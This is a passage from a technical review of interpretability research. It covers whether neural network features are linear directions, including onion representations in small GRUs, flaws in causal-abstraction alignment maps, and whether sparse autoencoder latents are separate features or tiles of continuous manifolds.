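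The strongest activations seem to matter most. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that a neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy.

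These results came from one model and look less clear-cut across many. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit and found that larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron is easy to describe, explaining one step in a large model may require including a great many of them.

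### A circle made of neurons

Neurons have an advantage over arbitrary directions because an MLP's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neuron axes part of how the network computes, unlike the axes of the residual stream. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which has length 1. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, so the length stays 1.41.

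That does not prevent a group of neurons from storing a continuous quantity. Suppose ten neurons have preferred orientations φ_i spaced 36 degrees apart, and a curve at angle θ activates each one by

r_i = ReLU(cos(θ − φ_i))

At θ = 10 degrees, the neuron at 0 degrees has an activation of 0.98 and the one at 36 degrees has 0.90, with smaller values for three others and zero for the rest. As the curve turns, these values change smoothly, and the list of ten numbers traces a closed loop. The next layer can recover the angle with two weighted sums:

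Σ r_i cos φ_i = 2.5 cos θ and Σ r_i sin φ_i = 2.5 sin θ

With these ten neurons, the sums are exact at every angle, including angles between the neurons' preferred angles. If each neuron adds a vector (cos φ_i, sin φ_i) to two dimensions of a residual stream, the result is a perfect circle of radius 2.5. The neurons together represent the angle, although each has only one preferred angle.

So the finding that most neurons have one main function is compatible with feature manifolds, but it counts against the idea that one has to discover the manifold before understanding any of its parts. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah asked whether a manifold might have a privileged basis, meaning a set of one-dimensional features that describes it especially naturally. Curve neurons are an obvious candidate, but the detectors that Gorton found in the gaps between the ten neurons' orientations suggest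 that those orientations are not special.

A list of neurons can also leave out what they represent together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. In the ten-neuron example, no single activation gives the angle. The neuron at 0 degrees responds equally to curves at 10 and −10 degrees, so telling them apart requires the activations of its neighbours.

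## The view that the hypothesis is false or too vague to test

Critics of the linear representation hypothesis argue either that it is false, because some networks store information in ways that no set of directions describes, or that researchers state it so loosely that no experiment could refute it. These criticisms apply to different versions of the hypothesis, which Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith (2024) with separating. The strong form holds that networks represent all their features as directions, so one clear counterexample refutes it. The weak form holds only that networks represent some features this way.

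### A network that stores position as size

The clearest counterexample comes from Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which keep a single state vector h. With each new token, at step t, the network updates this vector by

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

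Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, u_t is new content, and the gate z_t, with entries between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state u_t replaces. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order, so the state vector had to hold the whole sequence after the last token. The smallest networks, with 48 units, repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, and those with 128 or more made almost no mistakes.

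The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state vector, assigned some of the rotated coordinates to each position, and swapped those coordinates between two sequences. If they were right, the network would output a sequence with exactly those tokens swapped. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both methods worked on large networks and failed on the smallest.

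| Units in the network | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Position stored as size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The small networks appeared to store tokens at different scales instead. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so the network wrote each token at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next.

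Suppose token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and the three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A is then

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The first coordinate is larger, so the first token is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the second token is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the final token is A. The GRU can do this because it receives each token it outputs as its next input, which lets it remove that token from its state.

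A linear probe cannot identify the second token in this example. The first coordinate is a decimal number whose digits mark where A occurs, and the second coordinate is always 1.11 minus the first, so a linear probe can only set a threshold on the first. As that number rises from 0 to 1.11, the second token changes from B to A, back to B, and then to A again, so no single threshold works. The second position has no direction or subspace of its own, because all positions share the same ones.

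To test the idea on real networks, the researchers replaced the token at position j by adding a scaled difference of two token vectors:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old), with s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

They fitted the token vectors e and the scaling parameters g, γ, β and b. The table's last column shows how often the fitted values produced exactly the intended sequence. With γ and β both fixed at 1, accuracy on the 64-unit networks fell from 87% to 21%, so accuracy depended heavily on the changing scale.

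The search for subspaces was probably not too weak for small networks, because it succeeded on networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as inputs. The high accuracy of the onion method on the largest networks is harder to interpret, since those networks also have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the method can imitate the sharper gates of large networks. If so, a successful intervention does not prove that a network uses the encoding on which the intervention is based.

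The onion representation doesn't fit even Olah's broader definition of linearity, which has two conditions. It roughly meets the condition that concepts compose by addition, because the state is still a sum of token vectors. But it fails the condition that scaling a vector changes the concept's intensity, because making B's vector ten times longer moves B to an earlier position instead.

The result may not reach far beyond small GRUs. Thirty tokens in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions, which is a lot for 64 dimensions, while an onion needs only 30. Larger networks had room for separate subspaces and used them. An onion also suits a task in which the network needs the tokens in order, whereas a language model often has to retrieve one fact without the rest. Csordás and colleagues reply that language models also fit very many features into a relatively small residual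 stream, but they tested no transformers. Geiger, who co-wrote the onion paper, later wrote with Harding and Icard in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that they knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a variable of its computation non-linearly.

### Abilities without a feature of their own

Smith's doubts about the strong form would stand even if nobody had found an onion representation, because the many known features that are directions support the weak form but are little evidence about the features nobody has found. The strong form also encourages a plan to make AI safe by listing all of a model's features and checking them for anything dangerous. For that plan to work, every feature must be a direction, people must be able to understand each one, and the list must explain what the model does.

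A chess program shows how the last of these could fail. Suppose it chooses a move after searching through thousands of possible continuations. It may store board positions, scores and its final choice, but no single stored item has to contain the reason for the choice, because the reason is spread over the whole search. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit, as opposed to explicit. Some knowledge has to be tacit, since a system that looks up a rule for moving a knight still needs a mechanism for applying the rule, and that mechanism can't always be another rule it looks up.

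This argument is compatible with every feature being linear. Every board position and score in the chess program could be a direction, and the list of directions would still leave out how the search works. Researchers would therefore gain only a limited understanding of the model even if the strong form were true. The strong form is also harder to test because, when researchers find no direction for some ability, the model may have no such feature, or it may use directions that don't correspond to any concept people have.

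### What happens when any map is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that using non-linear tools to look for features that may be non-linear has a serious drawback. They studied causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher picks a variable in the algorithm and looks for the part of the network's activations that plays the same role. Swapping that part between two inputs should change the network's output just as swapping the variable changes the algorithm's output.

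Because the variable may not line up with individual neurons, the researcher first applies an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to the activation vector. The swap is then

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with some coordinates copied from φ(h_source))

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts. Most researchers restrict φ to rotations, as Csordás and colleagues did in their search for subspaces, and justify this with the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation.

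Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, under fairly weak assumptions any network perfectly matches any algorithm for the task. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs give different activation vectors, that each layer can lead to every possible output, that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm, and that it solves the task.

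A complicated enough map can itself perform the algorithm's computation. Since each input has its own activation vector, the map can identify the input from the vector and compute the value that the algorithm's variable would have. After the swap, it can output any vector that makes the network give the required answer, so the test measures the map more than the network.

Something similar happened in practice when language models from the Pythia family read a sentence about one person giving something to another and had to name the recipient. The algorithm tracked the order in which the names appeared. With non-linear maps, it matched even untrained models with random weights perfectly. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. On a second task, which asked whether two pairs of objects were alike in the same way, non-linear maps reached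 over 80% on an untrained network.

Linear maps gave more plausible results. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes the linear representation hypothesis look attractive, but they could not support this intuition with an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

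Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss representations like the onion, but those who allow any map can find whatever they look for. The onion study largely avoids this dilemma because its method is non-linear but tightly restricted. For a 64-unit network, the method fits 34 vectors (30 for tokens and four for scales), while the rotation matrix in the linear test has 64 rows. A specific non-linear proposal can therefore be as easy to refute as a linear one.

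The theorem also doesn't establish whether a map will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on names that were not in the maps' training data, accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues focus their reply on this. They compare the theorem to older philosophical arguments that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. They accept that a network matched to an algorithm by such a map carries out the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they don't think this explains much.

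Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation predicts what the network will do in new situations. Suppose a network compares two shapes, compares two faces, and then checks whether both comparisons gave the same result. If it really uses a general "same or different" variable, it should still work when arrows replace the faces, provided it can recognize arrows. A map that only memorized the original examples gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues think researchers should use predictions of this kind, rather than linearity, to decide which maps to trust, and that the best kind of map may vary between tasks and systems.

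### False matches with linear maps

Even a linear map can produce a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output.

Their example is an invented rule of English in which "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are". A competent model does not follow this rule. Suppose such a model has one coordinate for gender, which nothing later in the model uses, and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Let "man" be at (−1, −0.5) and "woman" at (1, −0.5), where a negative second coordinate produces "is". The model then correctly uses "is" with both words.

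Suppose the map treats the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 as the feature. Copying the diagonal component from "woman" to "man" then adds (1, 1) to the vector for "man", which becomes (0, 0.5). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model outputs "are". The swap appears to show that gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

Sutter and colleagues found such false features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A linear intervention can succeed by creating a connection that the model lacks, so a high intervention score is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model uses a feature. This weakens one of the usual arguments for the linear representation hypothesis.

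### Stating a claim that could fail

The charge of vagueness applies mostly to the weak form, which claims only that some features are linear. If a researcher finds a non-linear feature, a defender can always say that the hypothesis didn't cover it. Lee and colleagues point out that most papers in effect rely on this form, often only to justify using linear probes, steering or sparse autoencoders. Evidence also transfers poorly between settings and models. A gender direction that turns "king" into "queen" may differ from one that tracks gender bias in sentences about nurses, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

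A researcher can use a statistical test to show that activations line up with attributes such as age or occupation better than they do when the labels are shuffled. This is evidence that the match isn't due to chance, but it doesn't establish that the representation is linear.

Lee and colleagues propose to replace the general question with many specific ones. Each claim must name a model M, a location l in it, a feature, and a distribution D of inputs. It must also say whether it concerns the formation of a representation or its use. For formation, the researcher specifies the value y(x) that a probe should return for input x, a measure of error ℓ, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and offset b satisfy

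E_{x∼D} [ℓ(W emb(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

Here emb(x) is the activation vector at location l, and E is the average over inputs drawn from D. To test whether the model uses the representation, the researcher also specifies an intervention I that changes the feature's value. The model uses the representation if replacing emb(x) with I(emb(x)) changes its output in the way the new value requires.

The idealized weekday circle shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose all seven days are equally common, and let θ be a day's angle on the circle.

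| What the probe should return | Measure of error | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|
| The point (cos θ, sin θ) | Squared distance | 0 |
| The name of the day, from the highest of seven scores | Share of wrong answers | 0 |
| The day's number, from 0 to 6 | Squared error | 1.34 |

The first two features are linearly represented at any tolerance. The third is linearly represented only if the researcher accepts an error of 1.34, which means the probe is typically off by more than a day. So the same circle counts as linear or non-linear depending on what the researcher calls the feature. Lee and colleagues count it as a counterexample, but their own definition allows the probe's target to be a point with two coordinates, which would make the circle linear.

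To test whether the model uses the circle, researchers could move Monday's point to Thursday's position. If the model does use it, its answer to "what day is two days after Monday?" should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

The definition makes individual claims testable, but some tests are easy to pass. If the data contain only one vector for each day, and the seven vectors are in general position in six or more dimensions, a linear probe can return any seven numbers exactly, including the day's number. The formation claim would then hold for every possible feature of the weekdays. A serious test needs many different sentences for each day, with some held out for testing. Lee and colleagues also mention the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, which measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels.

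Another drawback is that a set of separate claims about particular models and features no longer explains why linear representations are common. Lee and colleagues list this question as an open problem, along with the mismatch between proofs about the last layer and experiments that work best in the middle layers.

### Which representations count as the same

Even a claim that names its model and feature may depend on the choice of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that anyone making such a claim should state which changes to the activation vectors leave the representation the same. Mathematicians call a set of reversible changes that can be combined a group, and the way those changes move the vectors its group action.

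The three most important groups of transformations are affine maps, similarities and isometries. Affine maps replace h with Ah + t, where A is any invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift. They keep straight lines straight and preserve the dimension of a subspace, but they can change lengths and angles. Similarities allow only rotation, reflection, shifting and uniform scaling, so they also preserve angles. Isometries are similarities without scaling, so they preserve distances too.

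Researchers often treat probe vectors and steering vectors as the same kind of object, but they change differently under an affine map of the activations. If the map's matrix is A, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep giving the same readings. Suppose both vectors are (1, 1), and A doubles the horizontal coordinate. The steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the probe becomes (0.5, 1). Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8, although the probe still gives the same readings and the steering vector still makes the same change. Calling them "the same direction" therefore assumes a particular way of measuring angles.

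Whether a change is harmless also depends on where in the model it is made. Ordinary attention has the same freedom that Park and colleagues noted in the last layer. It uses only the dot products between tokens' query and key vectors, so one can stretch all the keys along one direction and adjust the queries to compensate. Two models that compute the same function can therefore have different angles between their keys.

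An affine map can flatten the weekday circle into an ellipse, but the days stay in one plane and keep their order around a closed curve. Their equal spacing, cosine similarities and relative distances along the curve can change. So the claim that weekdays need two dimensions is more robust than the claim that they form a perfect circle. Theories that compare path lengths on a manifold with distances between concepts need the more restrictive groups of transformations. Every invertible linear map preserves the onion structure, because vectors that differ only in length still do so after the map.

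One objection is that the angles in a trained model are real facts about it, because training produces one particular set of weights. The paper accepts this, but a more general claim requires showing that the same angles appear when researchers retrain the model from a different random start.

### Replies from defenders

Defenders can accept much of this and still think the hypothesis is useful. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah wrote that he was not confident any of his definitions would last, and that definitions should change as researchers learn more. He recommended *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's book on how mathematicians improve their definitions in response to counterexamples. Olah also argued that an imperfect theory can be productive long before anyone finds the right one.

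The Othello experiments support him, because when the first probes failed, researchers proposed "mine" and "yours" as the features instead and tested them. Changing the features this way is legitimate if the new version makes a prediction that could fail, but if nobody tests it, the change becomes the evasion that Lee and colleagues criticize.

Olah's revision partly meets that standard, because evidence that features don't add or scale would count against it. Csordás and colleagues explain why their onion representations matter by quoting his remark that such a failure would mean going "back to the drawing board". A similar finding in a large language model would damage the hypothesis much more than circular features would, however many were found.

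## Are nearby dictionary directions separate features or pieces of one manifold?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often learn groups of dictionary directions that point almost the same way. If each feature is a single direction, these are separate but similar features. If the basic unit is a curved shape, they are pieces of one continuous shape, which the SAE has split up because it can only represent activations as sums of directions.

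### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues noticed these groups when they trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer. With 512 entries, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 entries there were three base64 latents, and with 16,384 there were many more. The researchers called this feature splitting, although latents sometimes merged too.

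Some of the splits followed real distinctions. Of the three base64 latents, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third was unexplained until the researchers found that it preferred strings that decode into ordinary text. The letter and digit latents also affected the output differently. The digit latent did much less to make a digit the next token, which is correct because the tokenizer would have merged two consecutive digits into one token.

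Latents with similar meanings had small angles between their directions. The earlier toy models had not predicted this, because their features mostly pushed each other apart and spread out evenly. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a model has many true features and packs similar ones tightly together. On this view, an unlimited dictionary would recover all of the true features, while a small one gives a coarser summary of them.

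They thought the directions were tightly packed mainly because similar features have similar effects. Several features might respond to full stops in different contexts, but all of them should predict a space and a capital letter, so their directions should be similar too. The finer latents still differed in what they predicted. One for "the" in mathematical text made words such as "denominator" more likely, while a narrower one for machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the".

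The same paper also raises the rival explanation, that features may have kept splitting as the dictionaries grew because some manifolds have no unique description as a finite set of directions. If so, there is no correct number of features to find. Bricken and colleagues added that the two explanations can overlap, because mixtures of a few features that are often active together also fill a continuous region.

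### What superposition leaves out

Jake Mendel of Apollo Research argued in 2024 that superposition alone does not explain where features lie. Suppose a researcher described every feature of a model perfectly in words, and someone else used the list to build a replacement activation space, giving each feature a random direction nearly perpendicular to the others. Tuesday would no longer be close to Wednesday, and the hundred latents for "the" would be scattered. Later layers that relied on those similarities would lose some of the information they used. Yet under the superposition hypothesis, nothing important would be missing, because the same features would be active on the same inputs. Adding a full table of the original directions would restore the similarities, but the table alone would not explain them.

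The argument counts against the idea that angles are an accident of packing, but not against separate features. Separate features might have similar directions because they have similar effects on the output, or because of constructive interference, in which words that occur together support each other's readings.

Mendel also considered the more radical possibility that SAEs might succeed because a model arranges its activations by meaning, even if those activations are not built out of the features SAEs find. In any space that arranges sentences by meaning, a sentence about a blue boat will be close to sentences about blue things and to sentences about boats. A clustering method would then find a "blue" cluster and a "boat" cluster, even if the space was not built out of those two units.

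### Cutting up a circle

A circle shows how an SAE could produce the same pattern from a continuous shape. Suppose n dictionary directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE may use only one at a time. For a point at an angle δ from the nearest direction, the best strength is cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin²δ. The worst points are halfway between two directions, where δ is π/n, so

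worst squared error = sin²(π/n)

If the SAE can use two neighbouring directions at once, it can rebuild every point exactly. At a halfway point, each direction then has strength 1/(2 cos(π/n)), for a total of 1/cos(π/n). This makes the code less sparse, because two latents are active instead of one and their total strength is more than 1.

| Directions | Cosine similarity of neighbours | Worst squared error, one active | Average squared error, one active | Largest total strength, two active |
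|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.050 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

Adding directions therefore helps in both cases, by reducing either the error or the sparsity penalty. Researchers call this tiling. As the dictionary grows, each direction covers a shorter stretch of the circle and the angles between neighbours shrink. Bricken and colleagues observed this pattern, so splitting and small angles cannot show whether nearby directions are separate features or pieces of one manifold.

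### When tiling would use up a dictionary

Each new tile on a circle helps less than the one before, but it may still help more than a latent for some rare feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when an SAE would do better to keep tiling. They assumed that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. An SAE with N latents then has to choose how many, n_i, to give to each feature i so as to minimize

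total loss = Σ p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N

Here p_i is how often feature i occurs, and L_i is the remaining loss when it does. If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and the SAE learns the N most common features.

For manifolds, they assumed that the loss on a feature falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents assigned to it, and that the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). In the best allocation, an extra latent would reduce the total loss by the same amount on any feature, so n_i is proportional to i^(−γ), with γ = (1+α)/(1+β). If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is less than α, it grows only as N^(1/γ), because most of the new latents go to the most common manifolds. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would find only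 five times as many features.

A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real SAEs behave this way. They estimated α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents are active in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. However, they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and their formula gives the slope as −(1+α), so α would be negative, which is the harmless case. They call their estimates speculative, and tiling would itself distort the frequencies.

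Their experiments with artificial shapes are more informative. SAEs trained on the surfaces of spheres kept improving slowly as latents were added, with β near 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped improving at about 2d latents for a d-dimensional feature. They had apparently learned a set of axes, with one latent for each end of each axis.

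This is probably because a latent switches on when the dot product of the input with its encoder direction passes a threshold. At radius 1, a threshold of 0.9 selects points within 26 degrees of that direction. At radius 2, it selects points within 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 the latent is never active. A fixed threshold therefore can't mark out a tile if the strength of the feature varies. The weekday and month circles that Engels and colleagues found do vary in radius, so Michaud and colleagues regard this result as the strongest argument that manifolds are not a problem for large dictionaries.

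They also looked for tiles directly. On a circle with 24 tiles, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but few latents in Gemma Scope had a neighbour that close. In one dictionary, the close neighbours were never active on 250 million tokens, so these latents could not have been tiles in use. An SAE trained on InceptionV1 had many more close pairs, but some of these may have been duplicates.

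### The cost of a wide feature

A circle is the easiest case, because features with more dimensions can need far more tiles. Dalili and Mahdavi proved a lower limit on the number. Suppose a feature fills a solid patch of directions in a d-dimensional subspace, its vectors have length t, and the SAE may use at most k directions at once on it. To keep every error below ε when k is less than d, the number of directions has to be at least

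C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. For a circle with one active direction, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles this limit. For a six-dimensional feature with one active direction, halving the error multiplies it by 32. With three active directions it only doubles again, and with six active directions, six are enough for perfect reconstruction.

The exponential growth requires a solid patch, so it applies only to features with many degrees of freedom. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bends through about six dimensions but doesn't fill them. The number of single directions needed to cover a curve is roughly proportional to its length divided by ε, however many dimensions it bends through.

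Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that a penalty on total strength favours extra directions even when a set of axes could already reconstruct the feature perfectly. This seems to conflict with the SAEs that stopped at 2d latents, but the proof assumes the best possible strengths for every input, whereas a real SAE has to compute them with a simple encoder. The proof also does not cover TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents instead of penalising total strength.

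In a test with artificial data, the number of latents a TopK SAE used for a 16-dimensional feature depended strongly on how many could be active at once. With a limit of 64, it spread the feature over about 32 latents, again twice the feature's dimension. With a limit of 32, it used 647. A four-dimensional feature took about eight latents in both cases.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested how SAEs divide up shapes in a language model. They kept the idea that features add, treating an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds.

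An SAE can represent a manifold globally, with a small fixed group of latents whose directions span the space it lies in. All the latents in the group help to reconstruct every point. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. An SAE can also represent the manifold locally, with different latents for different regions. They call this shattering if the regions barely overlap. Dilution is between capture and shattering. The regions overlap and several latents are active at each point, but no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

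They proved that capture is possible if k directions in the dictionary span the manifold's k-dimensional space, the reconstruction error is low, and every two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k−1). For a circle, k is 2, so the limit is 1/3 and any two directions must be more than about 71 degrees apart. Dictionaries with groups of nearby directions fail this condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they can capture the manifold.

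Their first experiment used 48 artificial shapes of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, placed in a 128-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many could be active at once. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, they shattered the shapes, and with many more, they diluted them. The same shape can therefore look like one compact group or many local features, depending on how many active latents the researcher allows.

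The second experiment used layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and studied concepts such as temperature, age, colour, years and weekdays. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. If the SAEs had captured the shapes, the explained variance would have levelled off once the number of latents matched the number of dimensions. It levelled off well beyond that point, which indicates dilution.

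Individual latents covered particular regions. Goodfire reports that on the temperature curve, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end and a latent for extreme heat was active at the other. Each weekday latent was most active for a particular day.

For calendar years, by contrast, most SAEs had some latents that were active every ten years, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues count this as tiling, but a simpler explanation for the ten-year pattern is that those latents were responding to the token for the last digit. Llama 3.1 splits a year such as 1987 into the tokens "198" and "7", and the researchers recorded the activations at the last token.

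The directions differed between SAEs, but the positions on each manifold matched closely. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the shape persists across SAEs. This is weaker evidence for a single feature than it seems, because they analysed only SAEs with low reconstruction error, which must preserve the shape whether the model built it from one continuous feature or from many separate ones.

### Putting the pieces back together

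If latents are pieces of manifolds, researchers need a way to find the pieces that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by cosine similarity, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail. The latents that capture a shape may be nearly perpendicular to each other, and latents that cover distant parts of the same shape may point in different directions.

They grouped latents by when they are active instead. Let s_i be +1 when latent i is active and −1 when it isn't. They fitted the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

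p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

The number h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. J_ij measures the direct link between latents i and j after controlling for the other latents. It is positive if the two tend to be active together, as in capture, and negative if one tends to exclude the other, as in shattering. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative links. A strong link of either sign puts two latents in the same group.

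The Ising method and a simpler measure of how often latents are active together both clearly separated colours, weekdays and temperature, but cosine similarity did not. This comparison used only three latents per concept, however, and cosine similarity had worked for weekdays in other models. When applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered temperature, colours and political bias without being given those concepts in advance. It also found a group of latents that tracked measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

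Finding a group of directions doesn't show that they form a manifold. Dog breeds would also have negative links even if each had its own unrelated direction, because a sentence about a beagle is usually not about a poodle. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the order and spacing of the activations inside the group.

Regrouping also becomes less reliable when concepts tend to occur together. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested this on artificial data containing 64 straight features and 64 curved ones. Single SAE latents explained 36% of a feature's variance on average. Grouping them after training raised this to 60–65% when features occurred independently, but only to 41–59% when they were correlated. A dictionary of three-dimensional blocks, the kind Fel and colleagues introduced, reached 77% in both cases.

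Yet some curved features were also split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Over ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, every feature fitted into a single block at least once. The researchers had built each feature as one unit, so the splits came from training, not from the data. A split in a language model's dictionary could likewise be an accident of training.

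Fel and colleagues suggest comparing descriptions by their length. If a concept is one continuous shape, naming a block and a position in it should take less information than listing several latents and their strengths. On DINOv3, an image model from Meta, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and most concepts needed two to four dimensions. This is a good reason to prefer blocks as a summary, but the model might still use separate features that happen to compress well.

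### Finding a manifold without a dictionary

Modell's probe doesn't require regrouping, because it starts from a known quantity, such as a release date, and fits the shape directly to the activations. The shape therefore can't be a result of an SAE splitting something up. But a researcher has to choose the concept in advance and may need tens of thousands of labelled examples. The method also assumes independence, which is unlikely to hold exactly for songs and films from different periods.

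Modell studied 17,381 places in the United States as well as release dates. The best function of location that the probe found in Llama 2 was easier to read than latitude or longitude. Modell then rotated the top 32 functions so that each was close to zero over most of the map. Many of them then picked out individual states, much as the functions of time had separated the decades.

The rotation changes neither the surface nor the space it occupies. One can describe the same activations as a smooth map or as a list of states. Rotating smooth functions tends to produce local patches regardless of the model, so the patches alone don't favour separate features. Patches whose edges closely followed state borders would be stronger evidence for them, because the method fits smooth functions and has no information about borders.

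### Observations that could separate the explanations

A sensible first test is to keep enlarging the dictionary. Separate features should stop splitting once each has its own latent, whereas a continuous shape could always be divided more finely, so endless splitting would be evidence for a manifold. An end to splitting would fit both explanations, because dictionaries also stopped devoting more latents to the artificial shapes with varying radius, even though those shapes were continuous.

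Comparing dictionaries trained from different random initializations is more promising. If the features are separate, the boundaries between them should fall in the same places in every run. If they are pieces of an evenly populated circle, no position on the circle is special, so the boundaries should shift from run to run while the circle stays in place.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, varying only the random initialization. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable latents mattered little for reconstruction and often responded to surface details such as word fragments.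 But together they spanned similar subspaces in every run, which suggests that the SAEs were dividing the same region in different ways.

The threshold for stability is too loose to show that most latents are separate features and the rest are parts of continuous ones. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If two SAEs each cover a circle with four or more evenly spaced directions, every direction in one is within 45 degrees of a direction in the other, so all of them would count as stable. The unstable latents are also not obviously pieces of small manifolds, since the subspace they span has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole activation space.

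A better test would compare where each latent starts and stops being active along a known quantity, such as temperature, across several runs. It would favour a continuous shape if these boundaries moved by as much as the width of one latent's active range, and separate features if they stayed fixed, provided that the inputs covered the whole temperature range evenly. With only seven weekdays, or mostly round-number temperatures, gaps in the data would keep the boundaries fixed even if the model's representation were continuous.

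Bricken and colleagues' explanation can also be tested on the model's output. If neighbouring latents are separate features with their own effects, moving an activation from one to the next should replace one set of predictions with another. If they are points on a continuous shape, the predictions should pass through intermediate values. For base64, replacement is plausible because no character is halfway between a letter and a digit. For temperature, one would have to check whether the model treats activations between "cold" and "warm" as a temperature at all.

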